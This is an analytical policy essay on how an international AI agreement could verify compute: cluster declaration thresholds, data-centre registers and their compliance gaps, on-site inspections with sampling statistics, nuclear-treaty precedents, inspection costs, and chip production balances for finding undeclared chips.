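These conversions depend on the number format. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so 10^20 operations per second could mean 100,000 H100s if measured in 16-bit operations or 50,000 if measured in 8-bit ones. Scher and colleagues offer a second measure, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits. Halving the bits doubles an H100's speed, so it scores about the same in both formats.

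The thresholds are so far apart partly because the proposals set different limits on training. A cluster reaches a training limit after

time = limit in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved).

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed would take two years to do that much computation, so a single cluster just below the declaration threshold is of little use for breaking the ban. Miotti and Aguirre would ban only runs above 10^27 FLOP. At the same rate, 1,000 H100s would take about 32 years to reach that limit, so Aguirre can leave much larger clusters unlicensed.

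Uses other than training also matter. The limits may have to fall as algorithms improve, and Scher and colleagues already allow for lowering their cluster threshold to 8 H100-equivalents.

### More sites for fewer chips

A low threshold brings in many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These ranges include all kinds of data centers, many with few or no AI chips, but a verifier might still have to rule those out. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities. A 10 MW threshold would thus give a verifier roughly as many sites to check as the IAEA has, whereas a 0.1 MW threshold could give it 14 to 43 times as many.

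The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is lower still, and it uses a broad definition of a cluster. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 Gbit/s connect them, or if they work on the same jobs. Three university research groups that each keep a server with eight H100s in the same building could cross the threshold together without knowing about each other's servers.

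The additional sites would hold only a small share of the world's AI chips, because most chips are in a few very large data centers. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the largest clusters. Authorities would begin to monitor clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest, down to 16, would take two years. This timetable is more realistic than the treaty's deadline of 120 days for a full register, and it implies that the first registers would be missing some small clusters even if every government tried its best. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged start also gives a state more opportunity to hide chips.

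They would also reduce the number of sites by moving clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents into larger monitored buildings. The owners would use their chips remotely, as cloud customers do now. This would make inspection much easier, but it goes well beyond reporting because it restricts where people may keep their computers.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also conclude that small data centers need to be covered. They plan for bad conditions, including a future in which developers can train a large model across many locations with little loss of efficiency. If that happens, exempting small sites would exempt much of what the agreement is meant to control. Baker and colleagues accept more risk from small sites. They set their threshold at "thousands" of chips, partly to avoid intruding on consumer hardware, and mention that a practical threshold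 might even be in the hundreds of thousands, close to the scale that frontier developers were approaching in early 2025.

A threshold also needs a rule about which chips to count. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, and their definition includes hardware that owners could repurpose for AI. The cluster's total capacity determines whether the rule applies. This prevents an operator from escaping the rule by relabeling chips, but it could also cover scientific supercomputers and rendering farms that have never trained a model.

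### What happened when governments required reports

Executive Order 14110 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power to the US government. The threshold applied to each data center separately, so a company with three sites of 90,000 H100s each would have had nothing to report if computing power was measured at 16-bit precision. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when the order ended, so the US experience gives little indication of how many operators would comply.

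Other AI laws base their thresholds on training compute instead of the number of chips. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 FLOP (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Neither law requires a list of data centers or chips.

The EU's energy rules are a better test, though they are unrelated to AI safety. Operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment must report to a European database. They must give details including the data center's name, location, owner or operator, and type, according to *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres*, a guide from the law firm CMS. The first reports were due on 15 September 2024, and later ones are due every 15 May, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*,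 a guide from the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA).

About 770 data centers reported in the first round, roughly 36% of those that should have, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Most eligible data centers were therefore missing from a compulsory register, even though the EU has strong courts and regulators.

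Much of this was probably due to disorganization. The EU published the detailed rules only four months before the first deadline. Most member states had not written the underlying directive into national law by August 2024, so many operators had to report directly to the European Commission, according to *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (Inside Energy & Environment, 2024). The response rate may well improve with practice. A European Commission (2026) draft would use the reported data to rate data centers on electronic labels, which might give operators a commercial reason to report.

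Still, an AI register with a similar start would be almost useless for finding a deliberate omission, because a verifier who noticed an unlisted data center would have to distinguish it from well over a thousand others missing for innocent reasons. The 36% response rate is also uncertain, because nobody has a full list of eligible data centers. The Commission estimated there were a little over 2,000. If there were 3,000, the response rate would be about 26%.

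The scheme has several gaps that an AI agreement should not copy. According to EUDCA, operators had to report on computing equipment only if they installed it after 6 June 2024. The same rule in an AI register would leave out every chip already in use. The Uptime Institute reported that in the first round, operators could also omit energy and water figures they had no system to collect in 2023. And the directive exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection, which are the sites a rival state would worry about.

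It is harder to judge whether declarations should be secret. The detailed EU rules provide for publishing only aggregated figures, EUDCA notes, so outsiders cannot see which data centers have reported. Operators have good reasons to want this secrecy. But a public list of declared sites would let anyone, such as a neighbor, journalist or competitor, point out a large data center that was missing from it.

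### Reports on how companies use their chips

A register of chips does not show what the chips are used for. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among different kinds of work, and that outside auditors check the reports. The purpose is to let a company prove that it has slowed its AI research.

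Dean and Larsen (2026) worked out the steps a week later in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. First, the company logs every job that runs on its chips, including the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. Depending on the job, the log also records the model, the code and the data. Next, the company converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and estimates how much capacity was idle. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them.

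In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for research that makes AI more capable and 19% to serve customers, while 7% is idle. Another 2% serves customers but also produces training data, which brings the share that helps make AI more capable to 66%. Under their proposal, the company would cut this share to around 20% and use most of the freed computing power to serve customers.

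Sorting the jobs takes some judgment, because safety research can also make a model more capable. Dean and Larsen would count such work as capabilities research. Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had placed in the other category, so that readers could judge the sorting.

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method would work against a company under strong pressure to cheat, but they argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. No trial audit has tested that figure. If it means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company with 1 million H100-equivalents could misreport 60,000 of them, nearly 4,000 times the threshold in the draft treaty. An error that large may be tolerable for checking whether research's share has fallen from 66% to 20%, but it is far too large for enforcing a limit on individual training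 runs.

The percentages also mean little without a complete list of chips. Lifland divides the audit into checking that the chips the auditors can see are used as the company claims and checking that the company isn't using others. Suppose a company declares 1 million H100-equivalents and uses 20% of them, or 200,000, for research. It also uses 100,000 undeclared H100-equivalents for research. The auditors could verify the 20% figure, but the company would be using 300,000 H100-equivalents for research, 50% more than it reported.

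The undeclared chips may belong to someone other than the company. Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about work that a company has done on computers outside its own systems, which they think could happen without any intent to deceive. They recommend that each report explicitly deny any such work. A denial would not prove that there was none, but a company that had done such work would then be making a false statement rather than just leaving something out. Dean and Larsen also want the reports to become part of companies' financial disclosures or of binding regulation as soon as possible, so that a false statement would have legal consequences.

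### Clusters below the threshold

Any threshold gives owners a reason to stay just under it. A cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach the treaty's training limit, but that delay is a safeguard only if small clusters work alone. Rahman found in a modelling study that large training runs are possible on clusters below the proposed thresholds. A list could therefore include every cluster above the threshold and still miss training runs that the agreement is meant to control.

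Rahman recommends that the rules count memory as well as speed. A model has to fit into the memory of the chips that train it, so a memory limit restricts the size of the model that an undeclared cluster can easily handle, even if its chips are slow. The definition by Scher and colleagues sets this limit at 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s. This makes the threshold stricter for some chips. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB, so ten H200s exceed the memory limit, while exceeding the speed limit takes 17. Counting memory adds little work for verifiers, because anyone who knows the model of a chip can look up its memory.

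Another remedy is to add up all the clusters that one organization controls, as Baker and colleagues do. This seems better than lowering the threshold for each site. A threshold of 1,000 chips per owner would require a company with 5,000 chips in 100 small rooms to list every room, but would exempt a university with 200 chips. A threshold of 16 chips per site would also cover the company, but it would bring in the university and thousands of similar owners.

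Control has to mean more than ownership, because a developer could rent chips from many small owners, none of whom would have anything to declare. The scheme proposed by Baker and colleagues would help, since it requires declarations from organizations that use large amounts of computing power as well as those that own it. The rules would also need to count subsidiaries and joint ventures together with their parent companies, much as tax authorities treat a group of companies as one taxpayer for some purposes.

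Scher and colleagues add a test that does not depend on ownership. Chips that work together on a job count as one cluster wherever they are, and owners may not split up a cluster or rotate chips among sites to avoid the rules. This would cover supposedly independent owners who pool their chips, but a verifier would need to see the network traffic or hear from someone involved to discover the arrangement. Ownership is easier to document, but a buyer can hide it behind shell companies, so adding up clusters is only as reliable as the records of who bought the chips.

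## How could inspectors check a declared site?

The most direct way to check a declaration is to visit the sites it lists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to enforce AI rules, rates physical inspection as ready to use now, although it is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, and five include tamper-proof cameras.

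The closest existing practice is US export enforcement, in which officials sometimes visit foreign buyers to check whether they still have the restricted chips they bought. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends steps for such a visit, most of which would also work under a treaty.

### A routine inspection, from notice to report

A routine inspection is a scheduled or randomly chosen visit to a declared site. An agency might visit the largest sites every year and choose the others at random, so that no operator could count on a year without a visit. The site in the earlier example declares 100,000 H100s, which is 12,500 servers with eight chips each.

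Before the visit, the operator sends a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving records, and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. Ideally, the agency already has the list when it announces the visit, because otherwise the operator could adjust it to match what is in the building that week. An operator could also claim that any chip the inspectors ask to see has just left for another site. To prevent this, Baker suggests requiring data centers to keep chips for a minimum period before shipping them elsewhere.

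On arrival, a few inspectors watch the exits. The others check staff credentials, then walk the halls with the rack map and count. At four servers per rack, the site has 3,125 racks, which a small team could count in a day. The count shows whether there are enough boxes, but not what is inside them.

The inspectors therefore open a random sample of servers and compare the serial numbers with the list. A matching serial number doesn't prove that a server is real, though. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a broker and two employees of a server manufacturer with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men staged thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be. Before a Commerce Department inspection, the broker and an associate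 allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. These are accusations, but inspectors should expect this kind of deception.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the stickers for tampering and testing that the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and request a signed attestation, which a replica cannot produce. The inspectors would first have to disconnect the server from the network, because otherwise a real chip in another country could supply the signature.

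If the agreement requires special features on the chips, such as activity logs, the inspectors also check whether anyone has altered those features. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this is easy if the chips come in packaging that shows tampering, which today's chips generally lack. In a more thorough audit, inspectors would use continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception and would destroy some chips to look inside them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that audits this thorough are not yet feasible.

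Next, the inspectors compare the site's power draw with the declared chips. This check is imprecise because estimates of how much power the chips need differ. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb gives 100 MW for 100,000 H100s, while Scher and Thiergart put it at about 130 MW, based on the data sheet for an Nvidia server. The 30 MW difference could power another 23,000 H100s, even using the higher estimate of power per chip. Scher and Thiergart also warn that the comparison is difficult at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips with other computers.

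An operator could switch off undeclared chips during an inspection, so months of readings from a sealed electricity meter would be more useful than a reading on the day. Cooling provides a second check, because nearly all the electricity chips use becomes heat. If the meter shows the site drawing 100 MW but the cooling plant regularly removes 130 MW of heat, some power is bypassing the meter. Spare cooling capacity is only weak evidence of undeclared chips, since operators often install it for breakdowns or future growth.

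Finally, the inspectors file a report that lists the serial numbers they verified, any discrepancies and the operator's explanations. Avellar and Grunewald want them to attach photographs that record the time and place.

### How many servers to check

Suppose that a list contains N servers, d of which are misdeclared, meaning that they are missing, fake or different from their description. If inspectors check n servers at random, the probability that they find at least one misdeclared server is

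P = 1 − C(N − d, n) ÷ C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that all n servers in the sample come from the N − d correct ones.

In the example, N is 12,500. If 1% of the servers are misdeclared, d is 125. For a sample of 300, the fraction is about 0.047, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one misdeclared server. The sample size they need depends heavily on how small a violation they want to catch.

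| Misdeclared servers out of 12,500 | H100s affected | Servers to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 10,000 | 29 |
| 125 | 1,000 | 295 |
| 12 | 96 | About 2,760 |
| 2 | 16 | About 9,700 |

Sampling therefore works very well for large violations. If an operator has removed 10,000 chips, inspectors would probably find out in a morning. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its declaration threshold at 16 H100s. To detect the removal of that many chips from a big site, inspectors would have to open more than three quarters of the servers.

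The formula also depends on inspectors recognizing every misdeclared server they open. If convincing replicas fooled them half the time, the chance of finding at least one with a sample of 300 servers would fall from 95% to about 78%. Repeat visits can make up for this, as long as the inspectors draw a new sample each time and the operator has not fixed the problem between visits.

Sampling still cannot find a site that is missing from the list. N and d cover only entries on the list, so the 3,750 servers that hold the example's 30,000 undeclared H100s do not change either number. If every entry is true, d is zero, the two C terms are equal and P is zero, even if the inspectors check all 12,500 servers.

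### Undeclared chips inside a declared site

Inspectors can find unlisted chips in the building they are visiting, but only if they search the building as well as check the list. The IAEA compares nuclear plants with their declared designs both during and after construction, a process it calls design information verification. According to Baker, its inspectors mostly look around, take simple length measurements and use satellite pictures, and they sometimes use equipment that can detect changes to a room or hidden underground rooms.

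Inspectors could look for hidden space by comparing a building's exterior and interior measurements. If a building is 200 meters long on the outside but the rooms and walls inside add up to only 185 meters, the operator has to explain the other 15. Visits during construction are especially useful because a basement is much easier to see before the floor above it is built.

Baker combines this practice with "undeclared item inspections", in which inspectors look for chips the operator has not listed. He considers four ways to hide such chips.

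| Where the undeclared chips are | How inspectors would look for them |
|---|---|
| In a server room, among declared chips | Count the chips in the room and check the identifiers of some of them |
| In an area that supposedly has no chips | Look inside, use equipment that detects chips, and leave cameras behind |
| In a secret room | Compare the building with its plans, and watch for construction with cameras, microphones and satellites |
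| On the move, to avoid the inspectors | Watch the exits of rooms and of the building, and inspect whatever leaves |

In the server rooms, the inspectors should pick racks from the floor plan instead of serial numbers from the list, because a sample drawn from the list cannot include an unlisted server. All four searches also require the right to enter every room, which inspectors at Tuwaitha in Iraq did not have.

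Baker's scheme is a thought experiment, and he says explicitly that it is not a policy recommendation. It seems practical for detecting large violations, because large numbers of chips take up a lot of room. Hiding 10,000 H100s would take about 310 racks. If each rack needs 2.5 square meters, including its share of the aisles, they would fill nearly 800 square meters. But the same capacity in newer GB200 chips, with 72 to a rack, would fit into 56 racks and about 140 square meters, the size of a large apartment. Inspectors would have to measure more carefully with each new generation of chips.

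### Seals and cameras between visits

An inspection shows what was at the site on one day. To cover the time until the next visit, the IAEA puts numbered seals on containers of nuclear material, and an inspector who finds a seal intact does not have to measure the contents again. The agency checked about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker. Seals would work well for chips in storage, such as retired ones awaiting destruction.

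Seals would be less practical on running servers, because technicians need to open the servers for repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center in which about 0.45% needed replacement each year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, and technicians would break a seal more than once a day.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors install their own cameras to see whether anyone adds, removes or alters chips. Cameras do not get in the technicians' way, but operators might try to replace the footage with AI-generated video. To make this harder, Avellar and Grunewald recommend cameras that contain a cryptographic identity certificate, with each camera in view of another. They also suggest adding laser scanners, which the nuclear industry uses to detect movement around guarded items, because a cheater would have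 to fool two independent systems.

Chips could also help prove where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 km away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and report that Nvidia is developing a version of the technology. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand an attack by a capable state, which could extract a chip's private key and have another device answer in its place.

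A simpler option is to have the owner send in some of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that US officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy. A chip that has left the country would probably not make it back in time. Nobody has tried this for export controls. Under a treaty, the chips would have to go to an office that both sides trust.

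### New START and the INF Treaty

Two nuclear treaties show how rival powers have inspected each other's declared sites. The first, New START, took effect in February 2011 and limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the two countries exchanged data on their missiles, bombers and bases, updated it every six months and verified it through inspections.

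Under New START, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides these into ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a Russian missile base, US inspectors chose one missile on short notice and counted its warheads, and a count above the number Russia had declared for that missile would show that the declaration was false.

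These visits were routine inspections, not challenge inspections, despite the short notice. Inspectors chose among sites on the other side's list and had no right to visit a suspicious warehouse elsewhere. The United States relied on satellites and other intelligence to look for undeclared missiles.

New START's 18 inspections a year could cover a large share of sites because there were few of them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 35 in Russia, or about one inspection a year for every two sites. START I, signed in 1991, allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, but it covered 70 sites. An AI agreement that covered 500 data centers would need about 260 inspections a year to match New START's rate.

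Politics can also stop inspections. The United States and Russia suspended their New START inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, while the IAEA kept its inspectors working. Russia later suspended its participation in the treaty during its invasion of Ukraine.

The other precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. To make sure factories were not secretly still making them, each country stationed monitors permanently outside the other's plants. Baker counts three plants monitored this way under the two countries' treaties, with teams of 30 living and working nearby.

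The monitors stayed outside the factories. A fence with sensors surrounded each site, and anything big enough to contain a banned missile had to leave through a few designated gates, with advance notice. At the gates, the monitors could look at an object, measure it, weigh it and, if necessary, X-ray it. This protected the factory's secrets while letting the monitors check what came out.

A similar gate could stop an operator from trucking thousands of chips out of a declared data center or bringing in thousands of undeclared ones. But monitors would have to search far more objects than they would for missiles, because an H100 fits in a backpack. Scher and Thiergart think the fences and cameras that data centers already have would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them.

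### Secrets, spies and interruptions

Operators have good reasons to dislike inspections. A data center may hold a company's most valuable models and its customers' private data. An inspector could be a spy, or plant a device that gives spies access later. Inspections might also interrupt jobs that customers have paid for.

Managed access, which hosts can already request at nuclear sites, addresses many of these concerns. Under New START, for example, the host could cover the warheads on a missile to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. A data center operator could likewise turn off screens and cover customers' names while leaving the chips and their serial numbers visible.

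Inspectors can also work from a narrow checklist. To verify an inventory, they need to count chips, read serial numbers, look into rooms and read power meters, but they do not need to see any model, code or customer data. Wasil and colleagues suggest that even inspectors checking for forbidden training runs could have just enough access to rule out such a run, without seeing exactly what the chips are doing.

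Some checks require access to data. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors reviewing a planned training run would see the data only under supervision. What they accessed would be recorded, and they could not take any storage devices away.

The host worries that inspection equipment, such as a camera, contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspector worries that the host has tampered with it. Under START I, the host escorted inspectors, provided some of their equipment and examined the rest, while inspectors could test whether their instruments still worked properly. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring data centers with devices that both sides have vetted. Each side would have to be satisfied that a device collected only the agreed information and that the other side could not falsify that information.

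These measures reduce the risk of espionage but cannot eliminate it, because inspectors would still be near sensitive machines. Baker answers that states accepted this risk at their nuclear sites. The comparison is fair for governments, but a company might object more strongly if it bore the risk while its government got the benefit of the treaty.

Disruption seems easier to manage. Baker assumes, pessimistically, that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. If inspectors examined one chip in each of 300 servers, the example site would lose 30,000 chip-days, or about 0.08% of its yearly capacity. The timing could matter more than the total, because a large training run may use every chip at once and stop when one server goes offline. Inspectors could wait until the operator next saves the model's progress, as long as the wait is short and someone watches the exits.

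### Inspectors and money

Nobody has published a detailed budget for inspecting data centers, but the IAEA's experience allows a rough estimate. The agency carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Baker quotes the agency as saying a full inventory check at a large nuclear facility can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days.

Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 MW, which is probably too low now. If each got one visit a year as large as the IAEA's, and each inspector spent 150 days a year on site, the agency would need about 230 to 470 inspectors. At the IAEA and OPCW pay mentioned earlier, $80,000 to $130,000 a year, their salaries would total between $19 million and $61 million. Travel, equipment, office staff and higher pay to compete with AI companies would add to that. By comparison, the chips at the example site alone cost about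 $3 billion.

Visits to data centers might also be shorter than the IAEA's, since reading a serial number is quicker than measuring plutonium. If a pair of inspectors took 15 minutes to check a server, five pairs could check 300 servers in two working days, although they would need more time to search the building.

Baker imagines a future with 2.5 billion AI chips worldwide, in which a serious violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching it. He estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year, not counting seals. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a figure of about 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide today. With that many, about 4,650 checks a year would be enough to catch a violation involving 10,000 chips, if all the chips were on the lists. Travel to the sites would be the main expense.

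Permanent monitoring costs far more. Teams of 30 at 500 data centers would require 15,000 people, so an agency could probably afford INF-style gates only at a few of the largest sites. For export controls, Avellar and Grunewald recommend starting with location checks, following up with video, and sending inspectors only for high-risk exports or when something looks wrong.

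## Can chip production totals reveal undeclared chips?

Sampling the servers at declared sites cannot turn up a site that is missing from the list. Factory records might, because somebody manufactured every chip in a hidden data center. If a verifier knows how many AI chips the factories have made, and subtracts the ones that owners have scrapped or declared, the rest must be somewhere else. The IAEA does a similar sum when it works out the material unaccounted for at a nuclear plant, but the chip version would cover the whole world at once. The chip balance is

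U = P − R − D,

where P is the number of chips produced up to a given date, R is the number retired by then (destroyed or beyond repair), D is the number that owners declare as of that date, and U is the number unaccounted for. If factories have made 20 million chips and owners have retired 1 million and declared 18 million, then 1 million are unaccounted for.

Each of these counts has a margin of error. If the errors are unrelated to one another, the margin on the result is

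ΔU = √(ΔP² + ΔR² + ΔD²),

where ΔP, ΔR and ΔD are the margins on the three counts. Suppose the production figure could be off by 2%, or 400,000 chips, the retirements by 200,000 and the declarations by 90,000. Then ΔU is about 456,000, and the true number of missing chips is probably between 540,000 and 1.46 million.

Most of the combined margin comes from the largest error, the 2% error in production. Even if inspectors counted the declared chips perfectly, the margin would fall only from 456,000 to 447,000. The production error alone is 400,000 chips, so a balance of exactly zero would still be consistent with four hidden clusters of 100,000 chips each. To notice a single cluster of that size, a verifier would need a combined margin below 0.5% of production, or below 0.05% for a cluster of 10,000. South Africa's uranium accounts had the same weakness.

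### What the public figures add up to

Koopmanschap and Barten did a rough version of this calculation with data from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. Of 20.2 million chips produced, 15.7 million had a known owner. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Only 15% of the total, or about 3 million, were in data centers that Epoch AI had identified.

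Nobody has declared these chips, so tracing a chip to an owner serves as a proxy for declaration. Assuming no chips have been retired, 4.5 million remain unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of them, leaving on the order of a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

That limit looks too optimistic because it assumes that every company with traceable chips would declare all of them. Epoch AI had not identified the locations of at least 12.7 million of the traced chips, so a known owner could leave some of those out of its declaration.

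Another problem is that Koopmanschap and Barten write of 20.2 million chips when the figures appear to be H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia and Huawei had sold about 3 million chips meant for the Chinese market by late 2025. Many were weak models designed to comply with US export rules, and together the 3 million chips supplied only about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which matches the figure for China above. The units are easy to mix up because the two world totals are almost the same. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives roughly 20 million actual chips by late 2025, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year.

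Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, while its H20, a model for China, counts as only 0.15. A verifier who finds a million H100-equivalents missing could therefore be looking for 400,000 B200s or nearly 7 million H20s. It would be safer to keep a separate balance for each model and convert to H100-equivalents only at the end.

The total is also a year old. The world's stock tripled in 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in the computing power sold each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year. If that holds for 2026, the total will pass 50 million by the end of the year, and a 2% error will be a million H100-equivalents instead of 400,000.

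The locations of more chips are now known. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 96 AI data centers, and the five with the most computing power had about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, more than all the sites behind the 15% figure combined. But total production has also grown a lot, so the share of chips with known locations may not have risen.

### How good are the estimates?

As an outside observer, Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip totals by dividing the company's revenue from AI hardware by estimated prices. For Google's TPUs, it starts from what Google appears to pay Broadcom, which arranges their production. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the resulting 90% intervals for particular chips and periods span about a factor of two. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia's chips and least confident in those for Amazon's.

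Even for Nvidia's chips, the uncertainty is well above 2%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed figures implying that the company had shipped 3 million chips of its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million. The difference of 460,000 chips is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, which is about as many as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced in total. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assumed slightly too high a price for Blackwell chips or attributed some of the revenue to the wrong generation.

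Public production totals show roughly how large the stock of chips is, but an analyst could not use them to accuse anyone of hiding 100,000 chips. A treaty verifier should do much better, because it could require chipmakers to hand over their shipping records.

Concentrated ownership makes it easier to compare production totals with declared chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Complete records from these five companies would therefore account for most of this computing power. Tracing the rest would take longer because its owners include dozens of small cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and ordinary businesses that buy their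 own chips.

### Why count chips instead of looking for buildings?

Very few companies supply advanced chips. TSMC dominates manufacturing and also leads in packaging, the step that joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of that memory, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest features. A verifier could therefore cover most of the world's production by monitoring a handful of factories, whereas data centers can be built almost anywhere and there are probably tens of thousands above 0.1 MW.

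Chip production has several stages, so a verifier can also check the count from one stage against the count from another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much processor, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers use. At 141 GB each, 100,000 unreported H200s would contain 14.1 million GB of high-bandwidth memory that a memory maker had sold. To keep those chips out of the production total, the memory maker and the packager would both have to falsify their books. Factories throw away faulty parts, so the counts would not match perfectly even if everyone were honest, but a verifier could learn the normal rate of waste.

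Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. They also expect covert data centers to be hard to detect, and they expect advances in distributed training to let many sites work as one, which would make finding large buildings less important. Chips are also more closely tied than buildings to AI work, which is what an agreement is trying to control. They would monitor both, but they expect chips to be the more reliable target.

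Their approach is to locate the chips once, through declarations and inspections or at the factory, and then keep them monitored. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the second step in more detail. The verifier would follow each new chip through manufacturing, testing, packaging and installation. The rules would presume against any transfer to a buyer outside the agreement, and any factory the verifier could not track would have to stop production.

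Koopmanschap and Barten argue that counting chips at the factory would still work if the agreement had to cover much smaller clusters. A building with 100 H100s is far harder to pick out from outside than one with 10,000, but recording a chip at the factory is equally easy whatever size of cluster it ends up in. A secret chip factory could defeat the system. They think nobody could build one for frontier chips today, and that if it became possible later, the factory would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centers a verifier would otherwise have to look for.

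This is a strong argument for chips that have yet to be made. If every new chip has a recorded serial number, the verifier can compare the factory's list with the declared list instead of subtracting one estimate from another. It can then identify each missing chip and the last company known to have had it. No such list exists for the tens of millions of H100-equivalents already sold, so the verifier would still have to rely on estimates, with their margins of error.

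### Chips that go missing innocently

A list of running data centers would miss many chips that had been sold but not yet installed. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The gap of 4 to 8 million is many times larger than any plausible hidden cluster. Chipmakers often book a sale when they deliver to a company that assembles servers, months before the chips reach their final owner. Declarations would therefore have to cover chips in warehouses, in assembly plants and in transit, all as of the same date. Otherwise an operator could explain away a large shortfall by saying the chips were still on their way.

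Gaps in old records are a limited problem because the stock of chips has grown so fast. In Epoch AI's data, chips sold before 2024 account for about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of the total at the end of 2025. The real share is somewhat higher, because the data cover Nvidia from 2022 but most other makers only from 2024. Still, if owners could not document a tenth of those 1.6 million, the balance would be uncertain by 160,000 H100-equivalents.

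Retirements are likely to become a bigger source of error. Epoch AI leaves them out of its totals, reasoning that few chips have reached the end of their lives compared with the number sold since. But it estimates that chips typically last three to six years, so the 13 million H100-equivalents sold in 2025 should start to leave service around 2028. If owners had retired 10 million chips, a 4% error in the records would add another error of 400,000 chips. An operator could also hide working chips by reporting them as broken, unless R counted only chips with the destruction certificates that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require.

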